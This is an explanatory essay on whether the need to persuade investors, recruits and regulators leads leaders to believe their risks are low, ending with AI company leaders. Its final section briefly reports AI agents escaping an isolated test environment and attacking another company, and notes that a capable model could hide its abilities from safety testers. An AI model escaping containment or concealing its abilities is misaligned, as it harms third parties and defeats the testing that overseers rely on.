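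In the model, the gain from self-deception is only what sincere belief achieves beyond a bluff. If the founder could say 6% just as convincingly while believing 10%, she would get the investor's money and still buy the sprinklers, so her best distortion would be zero. If a bluff achieves about half as much as sincere belief, as the Munich interviews suggested, k falls to 1 and the best distortion falls to 2 points.

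### When other people bear the cost

If the founder bears only half the cost of her bad decisions, her best distortion doubles to 8 percentage points, and she believes the risk of a fire is 2%. She might bear only half because a fire would also burn down her neighbours' houses, and her company would go bankrupt before it had paid for them.

The harm grows faster than the distortion. Bad decisions now cause a total loss of 0.16, four times as much as before. The founder bears half of that, 0.08, which is twice her loss when she bore all of it, but her extra persuasiveness more than makes up for the increase. Her neighbours bear the other 0.08 and get none of the gain. If she bears 40% of the loss or less, the belief that serves her best is that the plant cannot burn down.

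Beliefs about a danger should therefore be least reliable when the person who holds them gains from reassuring others and most of the harm would fall on strangers. This could apply to any hazardous technology, including advanced AI. A founder who cares about her neighbours has more reason to be accurate, because harming them would bring her guilt and grief as well as financial loss. But even she can go wrong, because in the model she sincerely believes that the plant is safe and so sees no conflict between her interests and theirs.

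### An audience that expects the distortion

So far the investor has taken the founder at her word. But an investor who has met many founders may know that they understate their risks by 4 percentage points. When this founder puts her risk at 6%, he adds 4 and concludes that it is 10%, which is what her evidence supports.

She now gains only from distortion beyond what he expects, so her gain is k(d − 0.04). She cannot change his expectation, and each further point of distortion is worth as much to her as before, so her best distortion is still 4 points. At that level she persuades nobody and still loses 0.04 through bad decisions.

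An honest founder would do worse. If she says 10%, the investor adds his usual 4 points and assumes 14%, so she loses 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. Founders would all be better off if they believed their evidence and investors believed them, but no founder can bring that about alone.

Investors can be right on average and still misjudge particular founders. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk at each of two plants, but one founder believes her plant's risk is 8% and the other believes hers is 4%. The investor can't tell who has deceived herself more, so he adds 4 points to each estimate, getting 12% and 8%. His average is correct, but he prefers the founder who has deceived herself more. In the model, she may have done so because bad decisions harm her less, perhaps because the harm falls on her neighbours.

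A founder gains less from self-deception when investors check her claims. Suppose the investor checks half the time, and when he does, he learns what her evidence supports and ignores her own figure. Her false belief then helps her only half the time, so k falls to 1, the best distortion to 2 points and the loss from bad decisions from 0.04 to 0.01. An honest founder loses only 0.02. If the investor always checks, the best distortion is zero. For a founder who bears half the losses from her mistakes, checking half the time lowers the best distortion from 8 points to 4.

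The investor also has to make sure there is evidence to check, because a founder who expects him to read her test reports may order fewer tests.

### Why competition might not remove it

*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) questions whether evolution or competition removes harmful biases. It proves that in almost every strategic interaction, a player benefits from some degree of almost any distortion in what they pursue, because other players respond to it. Such distortions will therefore not die out if players who earn more become more common. This challenges the usual argument, as the version published in 2007 describes it, that more profitable rivals drive out firms that fail to maximise their profits.

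In the worked model, the first point of distortion gains the founder 0.02 and loses her 0.0025, so a little distortion benefits her if belief persuades at all. Once investors discount every founder's claims, she loses 0.04 and an honest rival loses 0.08. Competition depends on relative performance, so the honest founder runs out of money first.

The theorem holds even if nobody is fooled. If one bargainer can see that the other is unreasonably sure of deserving the larger share and will hold out for it, he may do best to give way. For the bias to have this effect, he has to notice it or at least respond to signs of it. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), by the same economists, applies this kind of analysis to overconfidence and extends it to cases where people can observe one another's dispositions only imperfectly.

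This theory does not distinguish self-deception from selection. If overconfident founders outlast those with accurate beliefs, an industry could fill up with optimists even if no founder ever changed her mind.

### Winning more of less

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, tested how confidence affects bargainers. They paired 298 students in France so that partners had similar scores on a short quiz. Each partner then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, and correct answers added money to a joint prize. As in Munich, each student privately saw a coloured ball, which indicated whether she had done better than her partner and was right three times out of four.

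The students then learned that one partner would get 70% of the prize and the other 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they could argue by chat for three minutes, without revealing the colour of the ball. The prize then shrank steadily until one of them gave in or it reached zero after 30 seconds.

Suppose the prize is €30. A student who gives in at once gets €9 and her partner gets €21. If she holds out until her partner gives in, 15 seconds after the prize starts to shrink, only €15 is left. She gets €10.50 of it and her partner gets €4.50. Holding out earns her €1.50 more than giving in, but costs the pair €15.

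When one partner had seen good news and the other bad, the one with good news earned more. But pairs in which both had seen good news earned less on average than pairs in which both had seen bad news. Soldà and colleagues conclude that confidence made people richer relative to their partners but reduced what they earned. They call this an inefficient equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour, although everyone could do better if all of them changed.

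The experiment shows who wins and who loses when confidence varies. It doesn't show that those payoffs make people overconfident, since the ball had given the students real evidence and they reported their beliefs before learning how they would split the prize. It also doesn't show whether the confident students persuaded their partners or refused to budge.

The waste also comes from a different source than in the worked model. The founder in the model loses by running her plant badly, while the students lose by quarrelling. A founder could lose both ways if she insists on too high a price for her shares until the investor leaves, and then builds the plant with too few sprinklers.

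### When denial spreads

The founder's engineers could limit the damage by insisting on sprinklers whatever she believes. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) analyses when members of an organisation instead join in ignoring bad news.

In his model, colleagues working on a joint project all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial lets them feel hopeful until they learn the outcome, but they waste effort in the meantime. Nobody has private information, so nobody has reason to copy a colleague on the assumption that the colleague knows more.

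Whether denial spreads among colleagues depends on whether one person's denial helps or harms the others. Suppose the bad news is only that the plant will earn less than the engineers had hoped. An engineer still benefits if his colleagues ignore this and work hard, which makes the news less painful and easier for him to face, so denial limits itself. Suppose instead that the batteries may catch fire. If his colleagues ignore the failed tests and keep building, his job, shares and reputation are in greater danger. The truth is then more painful and he has more reason to look away, so denial is contagious.

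A group can settle into either realism or denial if the contagion is strong enough. Let q be the probability of good news, H the project's value after good news, and L its value after bad news, which is negative if carrying on does harm. Let w be the share of each person's outcome that depends on colleagues' work. Bénabou's condition is

(1 − q)(H − L) < w(−L).

The right side is the harm that colleagues' denial does to each member. The left side reflects how attractive it would be to believe the good news even if colleagues' behaviour were fixed. With invented values of q = 0.8, H = 1 and L = −1, the left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the right side is w. Realism and denial can then both be self-sustaining if more than 40% of each engineer's fate depends on the others. With a milder downside of L = −0.2, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is at most 0.2, so the condition fails even if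 each engineer's fate depends entirely on the others.

The condition also requires that people value hope moderately. They all accept the truth if they value hope very little, but they all deny the truth, whatever their colleagues do, if they value hope enough.

Caring about colleagues can push people in a harmful project further towards denial. Bénabou shows that this concern works like a larger w, because harm to people one cares about is also painful to think about.

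Denial mostly passes down a hierarchy. If a founder opens a dangerous plant, an engineer may lose his job and savings, while the engineer's mistakes affect the founder much less. The engineer therefore has more reason to adopt the founder's way of handling bad news than the founder has to adopt his. Bénabou finds conditions under which workers deny bad news if their manager always does, and are realistic if their manager is.

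People in this model deny bad news to feel better, not to persuade anyone, so their self-deception is not strategic. But the engineer's reason for denying a risk doesn't depend on the founder's reason. If the founder convinces herself that the risk is only 2% to win over investors, and acts on that belief, her engineers may come to share it for their own comfort, and then nobody insists on the sprinklers.

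Bénabou argues that shared optimism can be valuable when a project remains worthwhile after bad news but people would put in too little effort if they faced that news. He suggests that optimism may therefore help a young company get started but endanger it later, once the possible losses have grown.

He also cites evidence from the American housing bubble. Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of companies outside housing to buy houses at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell. The managers risked their own money, which is evidence that they weren't bluffing. But people who already believed in housing may have chosen these jobs, and the comparison does not show that the managers took their optimism from their bosses or colleagues.

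### Catching a colleague's confidence

In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested whether confidence passes from one person to another. They asked 425 people at a Canadian university to guess strangers' weights from photographs and to estimate how their own accuracy ranked among all participants.

Some participants first saw the answers of a supposed earlier participant whose guesses ranked at about the 25th percentile. In one version, this partner claimed to be at about the 90th percentile. In another, the partner correctly claimed a rank near the bottom quarter. Participants saw the partner's true rank in both versions.

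People who saw the boastful partner overrated their own rank by 15 percentile points on average. Those who saw the realistic partner underrated theirs by 11, and those who saw no partner were about right. Contact with a realistic person can therefore lower confidence, just as contact with a boastful one can raise it.

In five further studies, Cheng and colleagues looked at how far this influence reaches.

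- **To a third person.** They showed these participants' answers to 255 new people. Those whose partner had seen the boastful person overrated themselves by 9 points more than those whose partner had seen the realistic one. This is about a third of the direct effect of 26 points.
- **Over several days.** In another study, the gap was 21 points at first and 13 points about three days later. People who had seen the boastful partner also rated themselves 9 points higher on an unrelated word puzzle. Only half of the participants returned for this second part.
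- **Within a group.** When participants thought the partner attended their own university, the boastful version raised overplacement by about 20 points. When the partner supposedly attended a rival university, the difference was 3 points and not significant.

The participants did not notice this influence. In one study, they rated the boastful partners as the least influential and recognised that these partners were not very good at the task.

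Reading the number 90 may simply have pulled people's own answers upwards. This is less likely given that the same numbers had little effect when they came from an outsider at the rival university. Still, the participants had almost no idea how well they had guessed, and the prizes for accuracy were small, so an engineer who has seen the results of a failed fire test should be harder to sway.

The experiments support the idea that confidence spreads within organisations, but not Bénabou's explanation of it. In his model, an engineer joins in his colleagues' denial because it harms him. In the experiments, participants became more confident even though their boastful partner's mistake did not harm them. An organisation could therefore become overconfident even if its members were not harmed by one another's errors.

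The worked model leaves all this out. If the founder's confidence spreads to the people who would have corrected her, each point of distortion leads to worse decisions, so c should be larger. With a larger c, she does best with a smaller distortion, but only if she bears the extra losses and her belief responds to them.

### Can a belief follow incentives unnoticed?

The founder in the worked model ends up at 6%, as if she had calculated it. If she had done so knowingly, she would only be bluffing, so the model assumes that her belief responds to gains and costs without her noticing.

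Bénabou builds on a theory of selective recall that he published with Tirole in 2002. A person who receives bad news can attend to it or put it out of mind, consciously or not, and she later acts on what she remembers. If she knows she tends to forget bad news, she should distrust her memories of good news, much as the investor distrusts the founder.

Suppose that someone gets good news 80% of the time and always remembers bad news as good. If she is unaware of the habit, she becomes certain that the news was good. If she is fully aware of it, she can learn nothing from her memory, so she puts the chance that the news was good at 80%. That estimate is too high when the news was bad and too low when it was good. Bénabou finds that when carrying on after bad news does harm, fully self-aware people lose from denial on average, and people can gain overall only if they are partly unaware of their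 denial.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs respond to stakes. Mayraz (2011), whom Bénabou cites, assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain from a high or low price. This fits wishful thinking, but the participants had no one to persuade. By contrast, Burro and Castagnetti's *The ego is no fool* (2024), which cites *Deception and Self-Deception*, reports no motivated belief formation in strategic interactions.

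The model requires beliefs to respond to the losses from being wrong, but it is even less clear that they do. Raising the debaters' prize for accuracy tenfold did not reduce the gap in their factual beliefs, although the sums were small. If the founder's belief responds to what she gains from investors but not to what she would lose in a fire, the model gives no reason for it to stop at 6%.

In the model, she also uses the same belief to persuade investors and to run the plant. If Kurzban is right that separate systems in the mind can hold different beliefs, the belief she uses with investors could be much more distorted than the model implies without making the plant more dangerous.

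Even if evolution shaped how much a founder distorts her beliefs, an amount that once helped may be far too much when she is building a battery plant. Bénabou suggests that for most of human history, optimism about shared work such as hunting and farming usually helped the group, whereas with modern technology and finance the same optimism can lead to severe losses.

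## What does a leader's conviction gain from investors, recruits and regulators?

In the worked model, k stood for everything the founder gained by being persuasive, but conviction may be worth much more with some audiences than with others. An investor can check her accounts, an engineer sees her every day once he has joined, and a regulator can demand her test reports. They learn the truth at different times, and some of them have more reason than others to like an optimist. Some of the evidence concerns what leaders believe, and some concerns only how confident they look, which a leader with doubts could imitate.

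### Investors who watch a pitch

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, studied short videos that start-ups made when applying to five American accelerators, which are programmes that give young companies a little money and training. Each accelerator offered the same sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, to every start-up it accepted in a given year, so it only had to decide whether to accept each applicant.

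In the working version of the paper, Hu and Ma analysed 1,139 pitch videos from 2010 to 2019, typically just over a minute long. Software rated the founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words, and Hu and Ma combined the ratings into one score for how positive the pitch was. The score depended mostly on how excited and cheerful the founders sounded, and very little on whether they smiled. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software nearly 90% of the time about which was more positive.

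The accelerators funded 8.5% of the applicants. A pitch one standard deviation more positive than another was 3 percentage points more likely to be funded, or 2.6 points after adjusting for the founders' education and experience. Of the most positive fifth of pitches, 12.3% won funding, compared with 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Founders who used more words about their own ability were less likely to be funded.

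Investors who favour cheerful founders do not seem to be picking better companies. Hu and Ma looked at start-ups that had received early funding by 2017 and found that those with more positive pitches had done worse by July 2019. For each standard deviation of positivity, they were 8.9 percentage points less likely to have raised more venture capital and 4.3 percentage points less likely to have survived, and they had roughly 15% fewer employees.

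Enthusiastic founders' companies may have done worse because investors accepted weaker companies from them, not because enthusiasm harmed the companies. Suppose an investor funds every company he scores at 70 or above, and an excited voice adds 5 points to his score. He will fund excited founders whose companies deserve a 65 and turn away calm founders whose companies deserve a 69, so the excited founders' companies he funds will do worse on average. Hu and Ma prefer this explanation, but founders with weak businesses may also have put more effort into their delivery. The comparison rests on fewer than 180 companies, and too few had gone public or been acquired to show whether enthusiasm predicts the rare huge successes on which venture investors depend.

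Hu and Ma also ran an experiment with 102 Yale students who had taken a course on financing start-ups. Each student watched ten pitches, chose which companies to invest in and estimated their chances of survival. Students were rewarded for good choices and accurate estimates. A pitch that was one standard deviation more positive raised the estimated chance of survival by 2 percentage points, from an average of 31%. The companies with more positive pitches had actually been less likely to survive.

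Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the resulting bias in the students' choices to mistaken beliefs about the companies, and the rest to a liking for positive founders. But most of the 82% comes from the students' failure to rate positive founders lower, as the companies' later record would have justified. If one counts only the 2 points by which the students rated such founders higher, the paper's estimates imply that beliefs explain about 40% of the effect.

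Nobody measured what the founders believed, so a founder who privately expected to fail but had a lively voice would have scored as well as a true believer. Twelve studies by the researcher Chia-Jung Tsay, described in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists*, did not measure belief either. Tsay asked investors to guess who had won pitch competitions, and those who watched silent video guessed best. The Munich interviews are better evidence that belief itself persuades, although employers there had much less at stake than investors do.

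Enthusiasm can also put people off when they distrust the claim behind it. In *How to Disclose?* (2026), a crowdfunding study, people read statements about how a project used AI. They were less willing to pledge money when the wording was very positive (an average rating of 3.2) than when it was moderate (4.6). They suspected the creator of exaggerating the use of AI and thought the creator less competent.

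### A loan that only an optimist would accept

An investor can also fund an overoptimistic founder without believing her. *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2009) presents a model in which optimistic founders choose short-term debt and realistic ones choose long-term debt. According to Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism*, the investor charges less for the short-term loan because he gains control if the founder cannot repay it, and he can then force her to change the business.

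Suppose the founder wants to borrow €1 million and the lender thinks her plant has a 75% chance of a good first year.

- **Long-term loan.** She keeps control whatever happens. She repays €1.2 million after a good year, while after a bad one the lender recovers only €0.4 million. He expects to get back 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = €1 million.
- **Short-term loan.** After a bad year he takes over, changes the business and recovers €0.7 million. He therefore needs only €1.1 million after a good year to expect the same €1 million.

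The short-term loan saves the founder €100,000 in a good year, but she loses control in a bad one. Suppose control in a bad year is worth €500,000 to her. If she is 95% sure of a good year, she expects to save €95,000 and lose €25,000, so she chooses the short-term loan. If she shared the lender's view, she would expect to save €75,000 and lose €125,000, and would choose the long-term loan.

The founder's conviction has won her a lower interest rate, even though the lender still thinks her chance is 75%. The conviction also has to be sincere, because a founder who privately agreed with the lender and signed only to look confident would lose €50,000 on average. A founder's choice of loan is therefore better evidence of her private belief than her pitch is.

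Landier and Thesmar tested the model on a large set of French entrepreneurs. Those whose expectations had proved too optimistic used more short-term debt, even after adjusting for firm risk. According to Chicago Booth, optimists with short-term debt also tended to perform better, perhaps because lenders had made them adapt. But the entrepreneurs' errors tended to persist and partly followed from personal characteristics. That looks more like a lasting disposition than a belief that shifts when they have someone to persuade, so selection may explain more of their optimism than self-deception does.

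Lenders can also write covenants into a loan, which are conditions that restrict the borrower or give the lender rights if things go badly. A model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) predicts tighter covenants when more news about the project is likely to arrive before the decision on whether to continue it. The effect is stronger when the manager is more optimistic and disappears when she and the lender start with the same beliefs.

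These arrangements protect a lender against problems that show up before the loan is repaid. Weak sales show up within a year, but a plant with a 10% chance of fire over a decade has only about a 1% chance in the first year. The founder will probably repay the lender on schedule without either of them learning whether the founder was right about the risk of fire.

### Recruits who already agree

An engineer can't spread his one career over twenty companies the way an investor can spread his money. He also has to decide on the job before he has seen much of the evidence, though once inside he may learn more about the batteries than the founder's investors ever will.

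In *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, Van den Steen (2005) explains why a founder's conviction would attract a recruit who already agrees with her. In the model, people can disagree about the best course for a firm even when they have seen the same evidence. A manager with a strong belief will predictably act on it. Recruits who share the belief expect her to make what they regard as the right decisions and to use their work, so they are keener to join. Those who disagree prefer to work elsewhere.

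In another paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, Van den Steen argues that people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions because they trust them to do the right thing. Engineers who think the plant is safe may therefore recruit others who agree, even if the founder doesn't encourage it.

A company can end up with mostly believers through who joins and who leaves alone. Suppose that 1,000 engineers could do the job. Of these, 200 are believers, who put the risk of fire at about 1%, and 800 are doubters, who put it at about 10%. If 30% of the believers and 5% of the doubters accept an offer from the founder, she employs 60 believers and 40 doubters. Believers then make up 60% of her staff but only 20% of qualified engineers. If 5% of the believers and 30% of the doubters on her staff leave during the first year, 57 believers and 28 doubters remain, and the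 believers' share rises to 67%.

If the founder in this example asks her staff whether the plant is safe, two out of three will sincerely agree with her, even though nobody has changed their mind. She may take this as confirmation from people who know the technology, but it mostly reflects who chose to work for her. The remaining doubters work among confident coworkers, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues such confidence spread from person to person.

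The founder's belief need not be exaggerated for this to happen. Sorting depends on how strongly she holds it and how predictably she acts on it. A bluffer could attract the same people at first, but she would have to keep making the decisions they expect from a believer. If she privately feared a fire and kept diverting money to sprinklers, her staff would notice.

### Chief executives who bet on their own company

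Phua, Tham and Wei (2018), in *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, tested whether employees and suppliers commit more to overconfident leaders. They used data on 1,921 American companies from 1993 to 2011 and inferred overconfidence from how chief executives handled their stock options.

Phua and colleagues classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice in the past five years, they had kept stock options that would have earned them 67% or more of the purchase price. A stock option is a right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, so a chief executive who can buy at $10 when the shares trade at $16.70 would gain 67%. Her job already depends on the company, so it would usually be prudent to take the gain and invest it elsewhere.

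In *Can Being Overconfident Make You a Better Leader?* (2018), Phua and colleagues report that employees of overconfident chief executives left their companies less often and held more company stock in their retirement plans. Employees who hold this stock could lose their jobs and savings together, so they are unlikely to hold it just to please the boss.

The working version gives figures for suppliers that depend on one customer for at least a tenth of their revenue. In a typical year, 7.2% of companies gained such a supplier, and an overconfident chief executive raised the chance by about 1.2 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between firms, the risk that a supplier relationship would end was about 20% lower under an overconfident chief executive. Suppliers to companies with such chief executives, especially small suppliers, also spent more on research. The link was clearest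 in industries where suppliers must make specialised parts that they could not easily sell elsewhere.

Phua and colleagues found that suppliers responded to chief executives' financial bets but not to how confident they appeared in media coverage. However, the media measure counted articles that described an executive with words such as "optimistic" or "cautious", which is a crude guide to what the executive told suppliers.

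Keeping the options costs a chief executive money if she is wrong, so she probably isn't bluffing. This makes the study better evidence about sincere belief than the pitch videos. It is weaker evidence of *over*confidence. The test isn't strict, since more than half of the yearly records in the sample met the definition. Among companies with dependent suppliers, those led by supposedly overconfident chief executives also later earned higher stock returns than standard models predict. Perhaps many of these chief executives were right, and employees and suppliers stayed because they could see that the company was doing well.

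Phua and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by looking at chief executives who bought shares in their own company and then did worse than investors in companies of similar size. Their companies also gained suppliers. But sorting could explain the results for employees. If doubters avoid a company with a confident leader or leave it early, the remaining employees will stay longer and buy more of its stock, even if the leader hasn't inspired them.

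### Officials who rely on the company's evidence

There is little direct evidence about regulators. Experimenters have paid people to convince employers, reviewers and clients, but no comparable study seems to measure a leader's private belief and then an official's decision. Any conclusion about regulators has to rest on what is known about how officials come to share an industry's views.

The permit official has less reason than the investor or the engineer to want an optimist. He gets no share of the profits, and people will blame him if the plant burns down. He can inspect the site, order tests and attach conditions to the permit. But he may depend on the company to explain the results, because few people outside it know the batteries well.

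The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), argues that companies can gain influence by giving an agency more technical material than it, or any outside group, can digest. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied American rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) and found that, before publishing its proposals, the agency had far more informal contact with industry than with groups representing the public.

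In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak describes how officials may adopt an industry's outlook without taking bribes or hoping for jobs. He argues that they are more easily persuaded by people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or know them socially. On his account, some financial regulators before the 2008 crisis sincerely believed that what was good for finance was good for the public.

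It is hard to prove that social influence caused this, because regulators and bankers had often studied the same economics and might have reached the same view without meeting. An agency can also acquire an industry's outlook by hiring from it, just as the founder's company became more optimistic without anyone changing their mind.

Neither Wagner's argument nor Kwak's requires the company's leader to be sincere. Sincerity might still help her when the official relies on her summary of the tests. If she has convinced herself that the fire test failed because of a fault in the rig, she can leave the failure out of the summary in good faith.

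### When an honest mistake is not fraud

Sincerity can also protect a leader after things go wrong. Von Hippel and Trivers thought people punish honest mistakes more lightly than lies, and American fraud law makes much the same distinction.

Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. To convict the founder, prosecutors would have to prove that she intended to defraud, and she lacked that intent if she honestly believed what she told investors. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, must show that she meant to deceive them or, in most courts, that she was reckless about the truth. Making a false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime only if the speaker knows it is false.

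If a founder says 1% when her evidence supports 10%, her legal risk depends heavily on whether she believes the 1%. Messages in which she admits to 10% could help convict her, and a self-deceived founder would probably not have written any.

The legal protection a leader gets from conviction has limits. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described when "wilful blindness" counts as knowledge. The person must believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A founder who suspects that a fire test has failed and tells her engineers not to send her the report could meet this description. She would not meet it if she never thought failure was likely, even if wishful thinking was the reason.

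*Omnicare* (2015) is the Supreme Court's main decision on whether a sincere opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had to file a registration statement before it sold shares to the public. In that statement, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US government later sued Omnicare over payments from drug makers, and investors sued over the statement under a law that did not require them to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

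The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is untrue if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false factual claim. But the Court added that even a sincere opinion can mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that the company has some proper basis for it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, but has not consulted a lawyer or has ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, the statement may mislead investors. The company need not disclose every fact that points the other way, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer when several senior ones approved.

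The rule about omissions matters more to a self-deceived founder than the rule about sincerity. Suppose she sells shares to the public and writes, "We believe that our plant is safe." She sincerely believes this, but partly because she cancelled an independent inspection and dismissed her chief engineer's warning, and she might have had to disclose facts like these. The investors in *Omnicare* sued under a law that applies to registered public offerings. Founders who raise money privately face Rule 10b-5 instead, under which their state of mind matters more.

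### Where good faith ends

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run many different tests on a few drops of blood, and raised more than $700 million from investors. When prosecutors charged her with fraud, her lawyers argued that she had believed in the technology and failed honestly. In January 2022, a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, and could not agree on three others. A judge sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

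Elizabeth Holmes may have really believed in Theranos's technology, but prosecutors also relied on statements about the present and the past that she was in a position to know were false. Theranos ran many of its tests on other companies' machines and hid this from investors. Holmes admitted in court that she had put two drug companies' logos on reports Theranos had written, but denied that she meant to mislead anyone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said Theranos had claimed it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but it took in a little over $100,000.

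An honest belief that a statement is true is a defence to fraud, but optimism about the outcome does not excuse a knowing lie. The appeals court that covers California held in *United States v. Benny* (1986) that a defendant who lies to get money cannot defend himself by saying that he expected to pay it back. Similarly, if a founder tells an investor that a fire laboratory has approved her plant's design when she knows it has not, it is no defence that she was convinced the plant would never burn.

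The jury did not have to decide whether Holmes had deceived herself about what the technology would one day do, so the verdict does not settle that question. Her faith in the eventual result may have made false statements about current results seem harmless to her, but this is speculation.

Regulators do not usually have to prove intent before they act. The federal agency that oversees American medical laboratories found failings at a Theranos laboratory that put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 it moved to ban Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, regardless of what she believed about the tests.

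The table compares the three audiences.

| | Investors | Recruits | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they can check** | Accounts, contracts and current test results, but not forecasts or rare risks | Little before they join, and much more afterwards | Whatever they can inspect or demand, though they often need the company to explain it |
| **When they learn the truth** | Within a year or so for sales, perhaps never for rare accidents | Within months for everyday problems, perhaps never for rare accidents | At an inspection, or after an accident |
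| **Whether they reward conviction** | Accelerators favoured positive pitches; optimists may get cheaper loans in return for giving up control after bad results | Believers may prefer a convinced leader; staff stayed longer with chief executives who bet on their company | Unknown, though a shared outlook may make officials easier to persuade |
| **Sincere belief or display?** | Hu and Ma measured display; Landier and Thesmar measured errors in founders' own expectations | Phua and colleagues measured a costly bet, which suggests sincere belief but not necessarily a mistaken one | No direct evidence about either |

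## Would the need to persuade lead AI leaders to believe the risk is low?

The head of a company that builds advanced AI, like the battery founder, needs to persuade investors, recruits and regulators. So one might expect her to convince herself that there is little catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. The argument has five premises.

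1. She needs money, staff and official consent, and has to keep asking for them.
2. People give these more readily to a leader who says that the risk is low.
3. She says it more convincingly if she believes it.
4. Her private belief shifts towards what she needs to say.
5. Neither the evidence nor the cost of being wrong pulls her belief back.

If all five are true, she will sincerely hold an estimate lower than her evidence warrants.

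An AI leader clearly needs the money. The economist Cowen (2026) observes in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the race to invest in computing power was intensifying even while AI leaders talked of a pause. Sincerity probably helps her too, as it helped the Munich contestants, because she would otherwise have to bluff for years to staff who see her every day. It is less clear that her audiences want reassurance, or that her belief would drift without being corrected.

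### Do her audiences want to hear that the risk is low?

The battery founder's investor worries about fire because it would destroy the money he put into the plant but not the rest of his savings. Believing there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone gives him no reason to hold cash instead of AI shares, since extinction would make both worthless. Smaller AI disasters matter more to him because they could bring lawsuits or lead a government to close the company.

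Warnings about AI risk can attract investors. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Yglesias (2026) recalls that people who worry about AI risk mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and that expectation matters more to an investor than the chance of extinction.

Some critics think AI leaders exaggerate the danger for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists their explanations: warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms, or encourage rules that let only a few large companies build AI. Alexander rejects all of these, partly because many leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. But if any of these explanations were right, the need to persuade would raise a leader's estimate of the risk.

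Recruits differ in what they want to hear. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. A leader who told him there was hardly any risk would imply that his work was unnecessary. An engineer who just wants to build products might prefer to hear that the risk is low.

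Reassurance should work best on officials. A leader who warns them about the risk may seem responsible, but she also gives them a reason to stop her. If the battery founder told the permit official that her plant had a 10% chance of killing the whole town, he would be unlikely to approve it.

A low estimate of the risk persuades some audiences but not others. An AI leader can't easily tell each audience something different, because what she says to one soon reaches the rest. She needs a position that will attract a worried researcher without alarming an official, and "the risk is low" may not be the best one.

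### How easily could her belief move?

The debaters' beliefs shifted by a few points on questions most of them knew little about. Experts know far more about AI, but their beliefs about its future are also unsettled. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the survey asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the median date was 2098.

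The researchers also disagreed widely about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power. Their median estimate was 10%, but about a quarter said 25% or more and almost half said less than 10%. A leader who wants to believe the chance is 2% could therefore do so without feeling unreasonable.

Events may not correct her for a long time. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the risk over the next ten years is 1% or 10%. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 52%. If she is badly wrong, she may find out only when it is too late to matter. Discussing predictions of extinction, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The same objection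 applies to confident reassurance, which is just as hard to disprove.

Safety tests give quicker feedback, but a leader can read too much into a good result. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that testers cannot try every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model could hide its abilities. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe.

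Bad results are harder to miss. SMARTmania reported that in July 2026, AI agents broke out of an isolated environment during an OpenAI security test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In November, Mills reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). In *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) summarises her report as finding that many employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable models could be released safely, and that some people questioned whether to train new ones at all.

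A leader would struggle to avoid hearing such news, but she could still explain it away by treating each failure as a fault her engineers have now fixed, much as the founder blamed the test rig.

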